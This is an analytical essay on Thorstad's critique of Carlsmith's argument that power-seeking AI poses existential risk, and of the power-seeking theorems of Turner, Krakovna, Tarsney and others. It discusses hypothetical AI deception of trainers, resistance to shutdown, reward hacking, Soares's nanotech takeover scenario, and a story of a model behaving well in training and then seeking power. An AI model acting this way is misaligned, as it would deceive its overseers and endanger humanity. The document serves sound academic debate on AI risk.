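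Carlsmith does not appear to have replied directly to Thorstad's blog posts or to the 2026 paper. Carlsmith's 2025 chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that Thorstad co-edited, presents the same six premises as the report, and Thorstad uses the chapter's wording. But in an essay written after the report, Carlsmith accepted a closely related criticism. He wrote that arguments for AI risk rarely examine the trade-offs facing an AI system that is not yet arbitrarily powerful, and called his own report "somewhat guilty in this respect".

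Thorstad asks for more than the argument needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns what a wide range of agents would be likely to do, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and his fifth concerns their combined effect. A thousand systems that each took a modest amount of power might together leave humans with very little, even if none of them aimed at that. Or a small minority of systems might be willing to go to extremes, but people could then use the well-behaved majority to stop them, and a defender of the argument would have to explain why the minority would win.

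### How badly misaligned would the systems be?

One argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that developers will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that the first claim is plausible only on a weak reading of "misaligned", while the second needs a strong one. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned in the weak sense but would not be a cause for concern.

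He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent considers some forms of human disempowerment much less bad than it should, so D in the calculation above is far too small. In rapid swamping, the agent values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm to humans, so G is far too large.

Training can produce the wrong goals in two well-known ways. The first is a mis-specified reward. Trainers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward something easier to measure. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The second is a goal that leads to the right behavior in training but not elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful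 it collected them and ignored the chests.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines the same sort of failure in a superintelligent system. People ask it to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to run more trials.

Thorstad accepts that errors of this sort happen and that some will escape detection. But he points out that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument depends on, and that many involve very simple agents. Russell's story also depends on a superintelligence with a primitive grasp of what people mean. To show how far language models have moved beyond this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused on the grounds that the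 aim was to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

The exchange is good evidence against the idea of a machine that takes instructions disastrously literally, but weak evidence about what a model would do, since a model can understand a norm without acting on it. Carlsmith had warned that a system's clear knowledge of how people want it to behave may reveal much less about its objectives than they would like. Thorstad himself says that a system bent on disempowering humans would hardly announce it. If a harmless system and a skilled deceiver would both give GPT-4o's answer, the answer is almost no help in telling them apart.

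How a model behaves in real tasks would be more informative than what it says about an imagined one. In a 2022 talk on his report, Carlsmith illustrated the kind of behaviour he feared with a system that people train by scoring it out of ten. If it were powerful enough, it might deceive them to get a ten or, in an extreme case, seize someone's arm and make them press the scoring button.

Milder signs of such behaviour in capable language models would weaken Thorstad's reply, because those models aren't simple agents in a toy environment. But someone who predicts catastrophe would still have to explain how a tendency to seek high scores would lead to an attempt to gain permanent control.

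Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", early failures that alert people to a problem while they can still contain it. This is one reason he gives the fourth premise a probability of only 65%. But he doubts these warnings would be enough. Punishing a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect, and more capable systems will be better at judging which lies those are. A lack of incidents could therefore mean either that the problem was solved or that the systems had learned to hide it.

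This worry is reasonable, but not every observation can count in favour of the risk. If incidents are a reason to raise one's estimate, then the absence of expected incidents must be a reason to lower it, at least slightly.

### Could AI systems take power and keep it?

Even a system that seeks power may fail to get it. Carlsmith lists ways AI systems might try, including hacking, stealing or earning money, paying or blackmailing people, manipulating politics and using weapons. He calls the list speculative and says the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it on a large scale is "non-trivial". He also stresses that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from disempowering humanity.

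Thorstad objected in his blog series that Carlsmith says too little about how these methods would add up to permanent disempowerment. The objection seems right. A system that steals a billion dollars might still be unable to keep the money once banks and governments respond, let alone stop all later generations from regaining control. The term "disempowerment" is also somewhat ambiguous. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three notions of it and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

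Thorstad believes that even nuclear war would be very unlikely to cause extinction. If he is right, anyone who argues for existential risk on the grounds that AI systems might get hold of nuclear weapons also has to explain what would happen to the survivors.

Carlsmith answered this in his talk by contrasting a hostile AI system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to stop people from cleaning it up. Unlike survivors of a nuclear war, survivors of a war with AI might have to rebuild while their opponent was still working against them. That makes the comparison with nuclear war less reassuring, though the AI would also have to survive the war, and it would need electricity and working machines. Carlsmith acknowledges that humans would have advantages too, since the world's infrastructure suits them. He adds that AI systems might gain power mainly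 by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. We can learn little about that possibility from the comparison with nuclear war.

Others think Carlsmith is far too optimistic. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls the 5% figure "much too low". He uses the shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith gives the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and says even this seems a bit low to him.

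Soares and Carlsmith differ most over the last of the three claims, that power-seeking systems would cause an existential catastrophe once people had deployed them. Soares thinks that high-quality thinking is the main thing an AI system would need to overpower everyone. In his example, the system designs microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. It could hire people over the internet to do the physical work. Carlsmith replied that it is harder to describe how a takeover would happen without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking, but that methods nobody can think of yet may be the largest part of the danger. Soares considers the methods already identified easily sufficient.

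Soares supports this by pointing out that ribosomes, the natural machines that build proteins, already exist. That is a reason to think such technology is possible, but it doesn't show that an AI system could design it correctly without years of failed experiments. The report notes that some science needs laboratories, workers and physical trials. If the claim is 77%, this step needs more argument by Thorstad's standard, and probably by a much more lenient one.

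Soares also thinks that long chains of premises produce estimates that are too low, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, and six premises at 90% each bring the total down to 53%. They may also underestimate how much the truth of the earlier premises should change their view of the later ones. Carlsmith discusses both problems and made his three-premise version partly to check for them. It gave him the same 5%, although he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. The fallacy explains little of Thorstad's total, which would be tiny even if he had given 100% to every premise except the third and the fifth.

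## Theorems that say optimal agents seek power

Carlsmith's case for expecting power-seeking is informal, but some researchers have looked for a mathematical proof that AI agents would tend to seek power. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which showed that in many idealised environments, an agent does best by keeping its options open for most of the goals it could have. The significance of this result depends heavily on what "most" means.

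### What Turner and colleagues proved

In the theorems, an agent moves step by step among a finite number of states. A reward function R assigns each state a numerical reward, which the agent receives at each step it spends there. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the discounted total reward.

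Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If V*(s, γ) is the largest total the agent can earn starting from state s, then

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

They subtract the reward of the current state because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has power 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to a second state has power 2/3, which is the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

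These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. To get a more general result, Turner and colleagues count permutations. They start with any reward function, or any probability distribution D over reward functions, and list every way of reassigning the rewards to the states. They then write X ≥most Y if, for every D,

number of permutations with X > Y ≥ number of permutations with X < Y

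The two main theorems compare sets of possible futures. A larger set contains a copy of a smaller one if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger set.

- **More options mean more power.** If the futures open from state s contain a copy of those open from state s′, then Power(s, γ) ≥most Power(s′, γ) for every γ.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose that actions a and a′ lead from s into separate regions, which the agent can enter only by taking those actions. If the futures after a contain a copy of those after a′, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), where P is the probability that an action is optimal.

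The proofs swap rewards between the matched states. Whenever the rewards make the smaller region better, the swap makes the larger region better. Each permutation that favors the smaller region is therefore paired with a different one that favors the larger region, so at least as many permutations favor the larger region.

In a simplified example, an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and settle in state A, B or C. It is so patient that only the reward of its final state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can go to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutting down is best only in the 6 where shutdown has the reward of 4. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on.

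Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. They conclude that such agents would usually stop people from deactivating them, if they could. They also conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Even within their model, the action that leads to more power isn't always optimal. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or a state with power 2/3, but the second move is optimal with probability 2/3 because the more powerful state is a detour.

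### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. His first objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, and this matters mainly at a later stage of the argument. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't switch off an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system was trying to do so.

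Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open and will take them from humans. He replies that disempowering humans might also close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with, and that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that agents seek power in the sense the theorems define. But power in that sense means a good position from which to achieve one's goals, which even an agent trying to save the whales would want.

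This objection seems right. If people can't switch a system off, they have lost one important form of control over it, but they would still be far from permanently disempowered.

His second challenge, threat durability, is that designers might easily fix the problem. Suppose they replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem now favours entering it. In the simplified example, if Dreamland has six states and the agent could otherwise settle in A, B or C, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in two-thirds of the permutations.

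A defender of the theorems might accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or the defender might say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but a defender who gives it abandons the counting argument. If six sheep-counting states deserve no more weight than one shutdown state, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

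The second answer is more damaging to the theorems. Nobody knows how to build a Dreamland for a system in the real world, so the simple fix is speculative. But the example shows that the count depends on how finely a modeller divides the world. The modeller could treat having counted one sheep and having counted two as one state or as two. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing which differences the agent cares about, but counting was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

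Thorstad's last challenge is the "motivational inertness" of permutations. An agent acts on the values it has, and how it would act if they were shuffled is relevant only if it could easily have had those shuffled values. He imagines meeting an old lady he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 permutations of these values, as shutdown was. This doesn't mean he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing made some values much more likely than others. Adding more crimes to the list would barely change that.

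This is the strongest of the three objections. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others, and note that designers usually try to specify good rewards. A modest effect of this kind can reverse the result. If training made each of the 6 permutations that favour shutdown 100 times as likely as each of the other 18, the agent would shut down with a probability of 600/618, or about 97%. The objection establishes only that we can't learn from the theorems whether training has this effect.

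Thorstad's case was broader in an earlier version. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a working paper from November of that year, raised five challenges against two models, whereas the June 2026 paper raises three against one. The other model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions. Its agent is willing to drain resources from a region it doesn't care about, and prefers to if they would be more useful elsewhere. (A longer version of the 2026 paper still argues against it.)

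The objections about premise shifting and threat durability appear in both papers. In the working paper, Thorstad also complained that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, a point now largely covered by the objection about permuted values. He added that the agents in the models lack moral understanding or motivation, and that they are wise fools, clever enough to defeat humanity but built on a crude model of thought. The last complaint seems weak, because a reward function can represent the preferences of even a very sophisticated agent.

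### Agents with random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that a rational agent with randomly selected desires would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, or give it more options later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and concludes that the results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

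A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Since most possible plans begin with roulette, an agent with random desires will probably play.

One of Gallow's results is that, for any two courses of action, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. When Gallow posted a draft online, a commenter objected that this misses the point when the courses of action are long plans, because nearly all the best plans may begin with the same step, such as improving one's technology, even if any two particular plans are equally likely to come out ahead. The objection is sound. In the shutdown example, the agent is as likely to prefer shutdown to A as A to shutdown, and the same is true of B and C, but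 three of the four possible destinations still require it to stay on. Gallow had already acknowledged in the exchange that there may be more power-seeking plans, but replied that such plans also tend to leave more to chance, and didn't know which effect would be larger.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis against both Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one option allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option also extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

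But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all the options in a way that predicts what such agents will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that would be happy with either of two outcomes prefers the first option, which guarantees it one of them, while the second gives it only an 80% chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. So we can't tell which option an agent will regard as more powerful without knowing which kind of agent it is.

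Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal. For an agent among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices, it may predict very little. Tarsney also notes that one agent can have power without taking it from another. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever any other suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. But people and AI systems that wanted different things, and wouldn't defer to each other, would be in at least partial conflict. This narrows the gap that Thorstad identified between gaining power and disempowering humans, but it doesn't show that the conflict would end in catastrophe. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

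### Agents shaped by training

Real AI systems are not optimal, and their goals come from training. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) addressed the first problem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* by showing that the result doesn't require optimal agents, only agents that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their settings. In their Pac-Man example, the game can end with a ghost killing the player, or with the player reaching a cherry or an apple. Any setting that leads to death has two rearrangements that lead to fruit, so the player survives in four cases out of six. This makes the result much more general, but it is still a count of settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. If they can redirect a system towards many outcomes, they may also be able to direct it towards a safe one.

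Turner later came to doubt the original approach. A critic had argued online that the best possible policy for a realistic environment would be absurdly complex and would tell us nothing about systems that people could build. Turner first defended the theorems as a simplified starting point, but later wrote that the critic had been right and that not listening had been "a serious error". Turner also decided it was a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the agent trained on it, because reward shapes an agent's behaviour but doesn't necessarily become its goal. Turner still thinks the theorems are of interest for agents that plan with goals of their own.

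Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, avoid that mistake by separating the reward in training from the goal an agent learns. They consider every goal that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and there may be many. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end both fitted this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

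Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can now reach appeared in training, so permuting their rewards always yields another goal that fits the training. If a patient enough agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations make it avoid shutdown. With n = 3 this is three-quarters, the same as 18 out of 24.

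This only partly answers the complaint that the model leaves out training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is a random draw from those that fit its training, and that the new states are completely cut off from the old ones. They list these assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. The random draw is the hardest to accept, and their own example counts against it. In the altered levels, the CoinRun agent went where it had always gone rather than pursuing an arbitrary goal, so training had shaped its behaviour in new states too, although not in the way its designers wanted. Thorstad's objection about permuted values therefore still applies, but only to unfamiliar situations.

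The premise-shifting objection still applies, since the new theorem is also about shutdown. So does the Dreamland problem, because a large enough network of unfamiliar harmless states would again outnumber the other states. The theorem also assumes that the agent never encountered the shutdown state in training. Developers could therefore make the theorem inapplicable by training the agent to shut down when asked, although the agent might still fail to do so in very different circumstances.

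### Arguments that don't need the theorems

Thorstad suggests that researchers turned to theorems because the informal arguments failed to persuade people. Anyone the theorems persuaded should now be less confident. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't rely on counting permutations, so it is no weaker if the theorems fail, and Thorstad needs his separate objections to answer it.

The same is true of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which describes how training could strengthen a misaligned goal. Suppose a system has such a goal and understands that its supervisors would penalise bad behaviour. It behaves well to avoid the penalty, and the high reward it earns strengthens the goal that led it to behave well. Once it recognises that training is over, it seeks power more openly. This story may be wrong, and it needs evidence that systems will develop such goals in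 the first place. But Thorstad can't answer it by pointing out that training makes some goals much more likely than others, because the story depends on training favouring the wrong ones.
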